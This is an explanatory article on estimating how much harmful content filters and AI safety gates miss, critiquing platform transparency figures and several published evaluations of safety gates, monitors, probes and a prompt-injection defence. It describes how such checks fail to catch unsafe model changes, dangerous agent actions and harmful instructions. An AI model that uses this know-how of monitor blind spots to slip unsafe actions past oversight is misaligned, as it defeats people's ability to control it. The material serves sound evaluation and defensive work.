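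Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject the method for a related problem, estimating the number of wrongful removals from those that auditors found and those that users' appeals identified. Auditors are more likely to recognize an obviously wrong removal, and users are more likely to appeal it. They call the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness".

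With two filters, the estimate may still be useful. Shared blind spots make the estimated total too low, so the operator can treat 100 as a rough minimum for the total and 80% as a rough maximum for A's catch rate. These bounds fail if the filters have opposite strengths. For example, a filter that reads only text and one that reads only images would have few catches in common, so the estimated total would be too high.

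Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a limit that doesn't depend on independence. When a platform leaves an item up, receives a report about it and then removes it under the same rules, it has confirmed a miss. The confirmed misses are a minimum, so they put a ceiling on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

In the paper's example, a platform removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, its catch rate can't be above 87.7%. If some people don't report what they see, the true rate may be further below this ceiling, but the ceiling still holds. However, the platform has to count correct removals by every route, including those made by a different system, or the ceiling will be too low. A small number of confirmed misses isn't evidence of a good filter, because it may only mean that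 few people reported anything. The paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the ceiling to any real platform.

### What platforms and AI companies report

Social media companies measure "prevalence", the share of content on the platform that breaks its rules. Facebook, as quoted by Wei and colleagues, says it samples content people have seen and labels what shouldn't be there. This is effectively an elusion test, and combining the result with the number of removals gives a catch rate. If a platform removed 300,000 hateful posts and two in 1,000 of the remaining 100 million were hateful, it missed 200,000 and caught 60%.

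The conversion works only if both figures count posts. Many prevalence figures count views, and one popular post can account for thousands of them. A platform could miss most harmful posts and still have a low view-based prevalence if few people saw them.

The counts in older transparency reports don't measure misses. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. Appeals stayed level, while successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but none of the three counts measures how much prohibited content Meta left up. In 2019, an expert panel commissioned by Facebook had asked it to publish its recall (catch rate) as well as its precision.

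The DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Davy argues that the law still requires the wrong measures, though the reporting templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) include accuracy, precision and recall. They also include a measure of users' exposure to prohibited content and the number of new restrictions a platform imposed after a complaint, some of which could be confirmed misses.

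Davy's criticism still applies because the rules don't define how to calculate these figures. The templates ask for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that figure is always 100%, because removed content contains no misses. Agarwal and colleagues add that a platform may define accuracy as the share of its decisions that weren't overturned after a user complained. That definition counts a wrongful removal as an error only if a user successfully contested it, so a platform could improve its accuracy by granting fewer complaints. A filter that removed nothing would have no errors by this measure, because there would be no decisions to overturn.

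The first reports to use the new templates cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight platforms. Most recall figures are below 100%, so the platforms that reported them must have counted some misses as well as wrongful removals.

We can go further, because accuracy, precision and recall together determine how much of the tested content broke the rules. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall, then

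share that broke the rules = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

The last column below comes from this formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, except ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
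| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

The platforms with the highest recall appear to have tested their systems on very different content from the others. TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the videos it tested broke its rules, which is far too high for a random sample of everything on the platform. The videos may come from content that users or software had already flagged, in which case the recall of 93.8% leaves out all the violations that went unflagged. Facebook's lower recall of 52% may be the more accurate measurement.

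The calculation assumes that each platform's three figures describe the same set of decisions. Snapchat's figures can't, because no single set of decisions could produce all three. Averaging over several classifiers could explain this inconsistency, and could also distort the figures in the other rows. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably reflects an unusual definition. Taken at face value, it means the automated systems missed 998 of every 1,000 violations, despite a reported accuracy of 98.9%.

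AI companies have used similar methods. OpenAI graded sampled ChatGPT conversations, which measures prevalence, but without a count of what each filter blocked, we can't calculate any filter's catch rate. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier on real dangerous actions that somebody had noticed and recorded, so the figure may suffer from verification bias. If people mostly notice blatant cases, and the classifier catches those more easily, its true miss rate is higher.

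### When the reviewers make mistakes

All these methods depend on somebody deciding correctly which messages are harmful. When harmful messages are rare, even a very careful reviewer can make more mistakes than there are harmful messages that the filter missed.

In the chatbot example, 0.04% of the passed messages are harmful. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of harmful messages and wrongly mark one benign message in 1,000 as harmful. If they read all 998,401 passed messages, they would mark 360 of the 400 harmful ones and about 998 benign ones. The operator would count 1,358 misses and calculate a catch rate of 31%, when the true rate is 60%.

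A larger sample doesn't help, because the reviewers keep making mistakes at the same rate. An operator who knows their error rates can correct the result. If *h* is the share of harmful messages that reviewers recognise and *f* is the share of benign ones they wrongly mark, then

true share harmful = (share marked harmful − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

With the right values, this recovers the true 0.04%, but the result is very sensitive to *f*. An operator who believed that *f* was 0.12% instead of 0.1% would calculate a catch rate of 77%, and one who believed it was 0.08% would get 49%. Measuring *f* to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 messages already known to be benign, according to Wei and colleagues' formula.

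ACEDS's worked example of an elusion test shows how easy it is to overlook reviewer error. Reviewers find five relevant documents in a sample of 383, which suggests that 400 to 3,000 of the 100,000 unread documents are relevant. The example assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant, about four of the five would be mistakes.

It takes less work to have a second person read everything the first reviewer marked as harmful. In the chatbot example, that is only about 1,400 messages in a million, and it would remove most of the careless mistakes. It wouldn't settle ambiguous messages, on which both reviewers may make the same mistake. It would also miss the 40 harmful messages that the first reviewer marked as benign, because nobody rereads those, so the review itself has verification bias too.

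People also get worse at spotting harm when they rarely see it. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite studies in which X-ray screeners detected fewer threats when threats were rare, because they became less inclined to report one. A reviewer reading the messages that passed the chatbot's filter would see about one harmful message in 2,500. Mixing known harmful messages among these would keep reviewers alert and measure how many they recognise. The operator would need to leave the planted messages out of the final count.

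An AI reviewer can read far more messages than a human reviewer, without the lapses that come from boredom, but it may make the same mistakes as the filter. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if a platform's automated system, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit will look good and few appeals will succeed, so the platform would have no sign of the problem. Wei and colleagues therefore require human labels for the final estimate, though people with the same training and rulebook can also misread a rule in the same way.

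Using AI to decide what human reviewers see creates a similar gap. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses language models to take content out of the review queue when the models classify it with high confidence as breaking no rule. This saves reviewers time, but they will miss the models' confident mistakes unless they also check a random sample of what the models took out.

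## How to check a published evaluation

A reader can often judge a published evaluation of a filter by counting its cases. The most important counts are how many harmful inputs the test included and how many of those the filter let through. Authors don't always give these counts beside the headline result, but a reader can often work them out from other numbers in the report.

Scrivens's two papers from March 2026 are good to practise on because their main result is a false-acceptance rate of zero. Scrivens reports that each of 18 classifiers accepted some unsafe changes to a self-improving system, and recommends a geometric check instead.

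The check looks at a system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It starts from a version that has passed a full safety test with room to spare. For a simulated robot, the room to spare is the margin *m*, the closest the robot came to any obstacle. A second number, *L*, limits how far the robot's path can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The gate accepts any change shorter than

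*r* = *m* / *L*

because a change that small can't shift the path far enough to hit anything. The accepted changes form a many-dimensional ball of radius *r* around the starting version.

### How many harmful cases were there?

In the first run, on a robot controller with 240 parameters, the gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and all were safe. Scrivens lists a false-acceptance rate of 0. That rate is the miss rate, which is undefined here because the run contained no unsafe changes and the calculation is zero divided by zero.

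There were no unsafe changes because Scrivens chose a step size at which nearly every proposed change would fall inside the ball. The typical change was about 0.005 long, and the radius was 0.0073. The classifiers had been tested on steps at least 30 times as large. At the smallest of those sizes, only about 19% of changes to a safe controller left it safe, so the classifiers had many unsafe changes to detect.

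The theoretical paper includes a test that did contain unsafe changes. Scrivens gave GPT-2, a small language model, extra training and then changed its parameters at random, 50 times inside the ball and 100 times outside it. A change counted as unsafe if it at least doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, regardless of whether the model gave harmful answers. All 50 changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of the 100 outside it were unsafe.

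Scrivens also reports that the gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes. That matches 50 out of 142, which confirms the count of 8 unsafe changes among the 150.

The gate rejected all eight unsafe changes. For that result, the exact method behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 31% on the false-acceptance rate. The bound is rough, because Scrivens decided how many changes to draw from each side of the boundary, so the eight aren't a random sample of unsafe changes.

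The test must also give each harmful case a chance to do harm. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that selects which written instructions a coding agent should keep. The tool runs the agent on a set of tasks with and without each new instruction, and keeps those that help overall and make no single task noticeably worse. Giampieri gave the tool five harmful instructions, and it kept none.

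Two of the five were "skills", which the agent reads only if it chooses to. It never opened them, so the tool discarded them as unused. The other three loaded automatically, but the tool first tries new instructions on tasks the agent has been failing, where there is little left to break. It reached no verdict on any of the three, even though one broke a task that had been working.

Giampieri wanted the tool to reject all five harmful cases and reports that it did not. The test shows, in Giampieri's words, that the gates "never keep what never fires, not that they catch harm". Accepting none of five harmful cases would normally put an upper bound of 45% on the rate at which the tool accepts such cases, but almost none of these five tested whether it can catch harm.

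A test set can also lack benign examples. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates on 38 pieces of finished work that AI agents had deliberately spoiled. The set contained no acceptable work, so the gates had nothing to reject wrongly. The results table lists wrongful rejections as "not measured", where many authors would have put a zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that a zero would have been true, but only because there was no acceptable work to reject.

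### What would an always-pass filter score?

A gate that accepted everything would have matched Scrivens's in the 500-change run, with 500 acceptances, no false acceptances and no safe change rejected.

Scrivens also tried the gate on larger steps, in a 200-step comparison with three other kinds of gate. The gate accepted nothing, so it again had zero false acceptances, as would a gate that always blocks. Neither result shows that the gate can tell safe changes from unsafe ones. In two further robot simulations, the gate accepted 107 and 105 of 200 changes with no false acceptances. Those tests are more informative, but Scrivens doesn't say how many of the rejected changes were unsafe.

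Kaur observes that the 250 safe prompts in XSTest measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, yet authors cite them to support safety claims. A filter that passes every prompt would score perfectly on them, so readers should check whether a reported XSTest score also covers the unsafe prompts.

Developers can actually run this comparison by disconnecting the filter and repeating the evaluation. Bhardwaj and colleagues did something similar when they tested their own software with the code that gives an agent its tools switched off. Three security tests still passed. One of them requires that no tool accept a file path, so it passes when there are no tools. Among 2,811 test functions, they found 14 that could pass because there was nothing to check. A team member had written one of the 14 that same day, after spending the day fixing the same fault elsewhere.

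### Did anyone check what the filter passed?

In the largest test, Scrivens applied the gate to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of further training. Scrivens reports "zero detected safety violations across 200 steps" in the abstract. The safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts.

The gate accepted 158 of the steps, and Scrivens ran the safety check 42 times. These add up to 200, which suggests that the check ran only on the steps the gate had not accepted.

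A second run, with 50 prompts, confirms that the prompts never ran on any step the gate accepted. The gate accepted 151 steps, and the check ran on the other 49. Scrivens credits the gate with saving 7,550 prompt evaluations, which is exactly 151 × 50.

The check ran only on steps the gate did not accept, which is an extreme form of verification bias, so it could not find a false acceptance. The second run could have had anywhere from 0 to 151 of them. A gate that accepted all 200 steps would also have had zero detected violations, because the check would never have run.

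The second run gives some reason for concern. Of the 49 steps that Scrivens did check, 20 failed. The final model also failed, with a score of 0.98 (49 of the 50 prompts). It would have passed if the gate had accepted only safe steps and training had discarded every step that failed the check, so at least one of those conditions must have been false.

Scrivens treats the similar acceptance rates in the two runs, 79% and 75.5%, as a sign that the mechanism works with any safety check. But the gate measures only how far the parameters have moved, so we would expect it to accept about the same share of steps whichever prompts the researcher used, and whether or not the steps were safe. Scrivens warns in the abstract that the experiment tests the mechanism and not the adequacy of the safety check. That warning is fair, but it omits the fact that no one checked whether the accepted steps were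 safe.

The missing evidence would have taken little time to collect. If Scrivens had checked a random sample of 59 accepted steps and found no failures, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted steps were unsafe. Judging by how long the two runs took, checking all 151 would have added about three hours.

### Were the labels independent of the filter?

A filter will have a perfect catch rate if its own verdicts define what counts as harmful. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a gate on a simulated distillation column, an industrial tower that separates liquids. Every five minutes, a language model proposes new target settings. The gate simulates the next 30 minutes with those settings and blocks the proposal if the simulation breaks any of nine safety limits. The gate's detection rate was 100% over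 1,839 proposals.

To calculate that rate, Rosenthal labelled a proposal unsafe if the gate's own simulation had broken a limit. The gate blocks proposals in exactly those cases, so the rate had to be 100% unless the logs contained an error. Rosenthal explains this in the paper, calls the calculation an audit of the logs' consistency, and does not present the 100% as a success.

That definition excludes the gate's real misses. In some runs, the plant drifted from its target and the language model kept adjusting its proposals to follow the drift. Each early proposal looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. The danger came from the sequence of proposals, which the gate never checked as a whole.

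The plant's behaviour is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the gate's verdicts. Under the conditions where Rosenthal first found the drift, the gate reduced the 95th percentile of the plant's accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. The number of blocks is less useful, because in 221 of the 590 blocks the gate replaced the proposed settings with identical ones.

Bhardwaj and colleagues took more care to keep their labels independent of the gates. In their main test set, a program damages finished work in a fixed way, such as emptying a file, and the type of damage determines the label before any gate runs. A separate automatic check confirms that the damaging program can't use a gate.

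They also describe a shortcut that would ruin the measurement. Testers who damage work automatically usually discard changes that turn out to be harmless. If a tester assumes that any change the gate doesn't flag is harmless, the tester will discard every miss, and the measured miss rate will be zero for any gate.

Misses can also be left out by accident. In an early run of the same study, 84 of 233 cases returned a code meaning that the gate could not run. But 24 of the checking programs were returning that code for empty or malformed files, which they should have rejected. The 84 cases were excluded from the denominator, and the miss rate on the rest looked perfect. A reader can check for this by comparing the total of caught and missed cases with the size of the test set.

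A test with correct labels can still be too similar to the cases used to fix the filter. After repairing the faults that their test set had revealed, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured no misses in 171 damaged cases. They then tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which keeps a document's structure but removes its content. The gates missed 14 of 60 cases (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One gate accepted a data protection agreement that had all the required clause headings but no clauses.

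The format of test inputs can also reveal their labels. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a filter they built to inspect text before it reaches software that connects a language model to outside tools. About two-thirds of their 5,000 test items are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone reveals whether the item is malicious. Adding a wrapper to the same texts raised the catch rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false-block rate from 21.2% to 3.2%, so some of CASCADE's apparent accuracy came from the wrappers.

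### Which rate does the headline state?

CASCADE can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. The audit reports the results of one run of the filter twice, once counting referrals as blocks and once not.

| What counts as a block | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and referrals | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocks only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

The filter referred 3,424 of the 5,000 requests, or 68.5%, and blocked only 51. The first row applies to a company with enough staff to review two-thirds of its traffic. If the software lets referred requests through while they wait for review, the second row applies, and the filter blocks a larger share of benign requests than of malicious ones.

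None of the 51 blocks came from the process that the documentation describes. CASCADE made 24 of them within the first 48 requests, while it was still adjusting its thresholds. After that, the blocking threshold never stopped another request. The other 27 came from a component that was meant to inspect outputs but was reading the start of each input. For example, it blocked someone who asked how to reset a forgotten password. An early version of the paper also presented the results of one component, run alone, as those of the complete system.

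Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then examined six other defences against the same kind of attack. Three papers report a usable false-block rate, two report none, and the figures in the sixth are for the tool that carried out the attacks. The usable rates depend heavily on settings. MINDGUARD's rate, for example, is 0.9% at the threshold its developers highlight and as high as 38.9% at a more permissive one.

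The audit also found that Siameh and colleagues claim a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94% in their abstract, while the averages in their table are 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for three separate measures. In an earlier version of their paper, Jamshidi and colleagues mislabelled the shares of benign requests that the defence had passed (91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0%) as false-positive rates. They have since corrected the error.

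Changing the denominator can make a small number of accepted unsafe changes look negligible. Scrivens ran the geometric gate five times on a simulated robot arm surrounded by obstacles, with 400 checks per run. In one run, the gate accepted six unsafe changes. Scrivens gives the average as 1.4 per run, or 0.35% of the 400 checks.

That percentage is a share of all checks, but Scrivens defines the false-acceptance rate as a share of unsafe changes only. Scrivens doesn't say how many unsafe changes the gate checked in that run. If there were only the six it missed, its false-acceptance rate was 100%, but if there were 100, the rate was 6%.

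The total is also uncertain. An average of 1.4 over five runs makes seven false acceptances, not six, so one of the four runs that Scrivens describes as clean probably had a false acceptance. The paper's standard deviation of 2.6 fits that explanation. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions any of these acceptances, and the summary table lists the rate as 0.

A headline result can also measure something other than what the reader cares about. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using probes, which read a language model's internal activity. A user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, and one trained to predict unsafe answers gave 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the answer was safe. Anyone who used the first probe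 to measure how often the model misbehaves would have counted this refusal as a failure.

The choice of task affects which tool looks better. The researchers compared probes with a group of three safety classifiers that read text. In recognising harmful requests, the probes ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the group. The probes lost that advantage in predicting unsafe answers, where they scored 83% and the group scored 84%. In a later experiment, a probe trained directly on whether answers were safe reached 98.3% for one model. Probes can therefore predict behaviour, but a high score for recognising harmful requests doesn't establish that they do.

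*Latent Safety Probes* reports an undefined score for one scenario. All the answers in a separate set of behaviour labels belonged to the same class, so there was no pair of safe and unsafe answers to rank.

### What does the proof assume?

Scrivens has a good reply to the complaint about missing unsafe cases. A valid proof covers every change inside the ball, including those nobody tried, so it doesn't need a test. Philipp's proof checker has the same advantage over a sample of five false proofs.

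In the theoretical paper, Scrivens also addresses the objection that the gate's zero false-acceptance rate is no more certain than a good classifier's near-zero rate, because the gate's rate depends on *L*. Scrivens answers that the two fail for different reasons. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that a classifier uses, the classifier can't reach zero false acceptances without rejecting every safe change. The gate's zero rate depends on whether *L* is correct, which engineers can check and improve. For robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens derives *L* mathematically instead of estimating it.

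This is a real difference, but it makes the proof the evidence and the 500 acceptances little more than a demonstration. The reader then needs to examine what the proof assumes. It assumes that the starting version is safe with margin *m* on a fixed list of routes (100 in the first test) and that *L* is large enough for every change inside the ball. It doesn't cover a new route or an obstacle in a new place. Scrivens acknowledges this restriction and points out that safety standards for aircraft software and cars accept similar ones.

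The value of *L* in the 500-change run was estimated rather than proven. Scrivens tried 300 changes, took the largest effect and multiplied it by 2.5, which gave 44.57. Scrivens also reports mathematically derived values of 112 and 141 for controllers of the same size. Either one would shrink the radius by more than half, to well below the length of a typical change in that run. A gate with a proven radius would probably have rejected nearly all of the 500 changes that the gate with the estimated radius accepted.

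Estimates can fail even for small systems. The robot arm's controller has only 496 parameters, but the gate in that test used estimated values of *L* and accepted some unsafe changes. It would have accepted none if the proof's assumptions had held.

For language models, Scrivens has only estimates of *L*, and the GPT-2 figures suggest that the estimate for that model was too low. Dividing the reported margin of 16.31 by the reported *L* of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the vector of the model's adjustable parameters, "for meaningful demonstration". The eight unsafe changes all lay more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the starting version, but a gate with the uncapped radius would have accepted any that lay within about 97. The cap has no proof behind it, and it may be the only reason the test shows no false acceptances.

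### How common is the confusion?

These examples show that authors sometimes report the acceptance of safe cases as evidence of catching unsafe ones, but not how often. They aren't a random sample of published evaluations, and the clearest example, the two papers by Scrivens, is one author's work on one gate. Giampieri, Rosenthal, and Bhardwaj and colleagues all noticed a similar gap in their own results and reported it, so the confusion is not universal.

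The audit of six defences is the closest to a count, but it covers the opposite omission, where figures for benign inputs are missing. Three of the six lack a usable figure. Even if the six were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 88%.

A proper estimate would require taking a random sample of published filter evaluations and recording how many harmful cases each one contained. A sample of 100 evaluations would make the estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Medical researchers have already made such a count for verification bias.

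### A short reporting table

A developer could answer most of these questions in one table, printed beside the headline result. The version below covers three of Scrivens's tests.

| What to report | 500-change run | GPT-2 test | Qwen test, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as harmful | hitting an obstacle on a listed route | at least doubling the perplexity | failing a check with 50 prompts |
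| Harmful cases in the test | 0 | 8 | at least 20 |
| Harmful cases that the gate passed | not measured | 0 of 8 | not measured |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | none | about 31% | none |
| Benign cases that the gate blocked | 0 of 500 | 92 of 142 | at least 29 |
| Passed cases that somebody checked | 500 of 500 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 151 |
| Could an always-pass gate match the headline? | yes | no | yes |
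| Where *L* came from | an estimate | an estimate, with a cap on the radius | an estimate |
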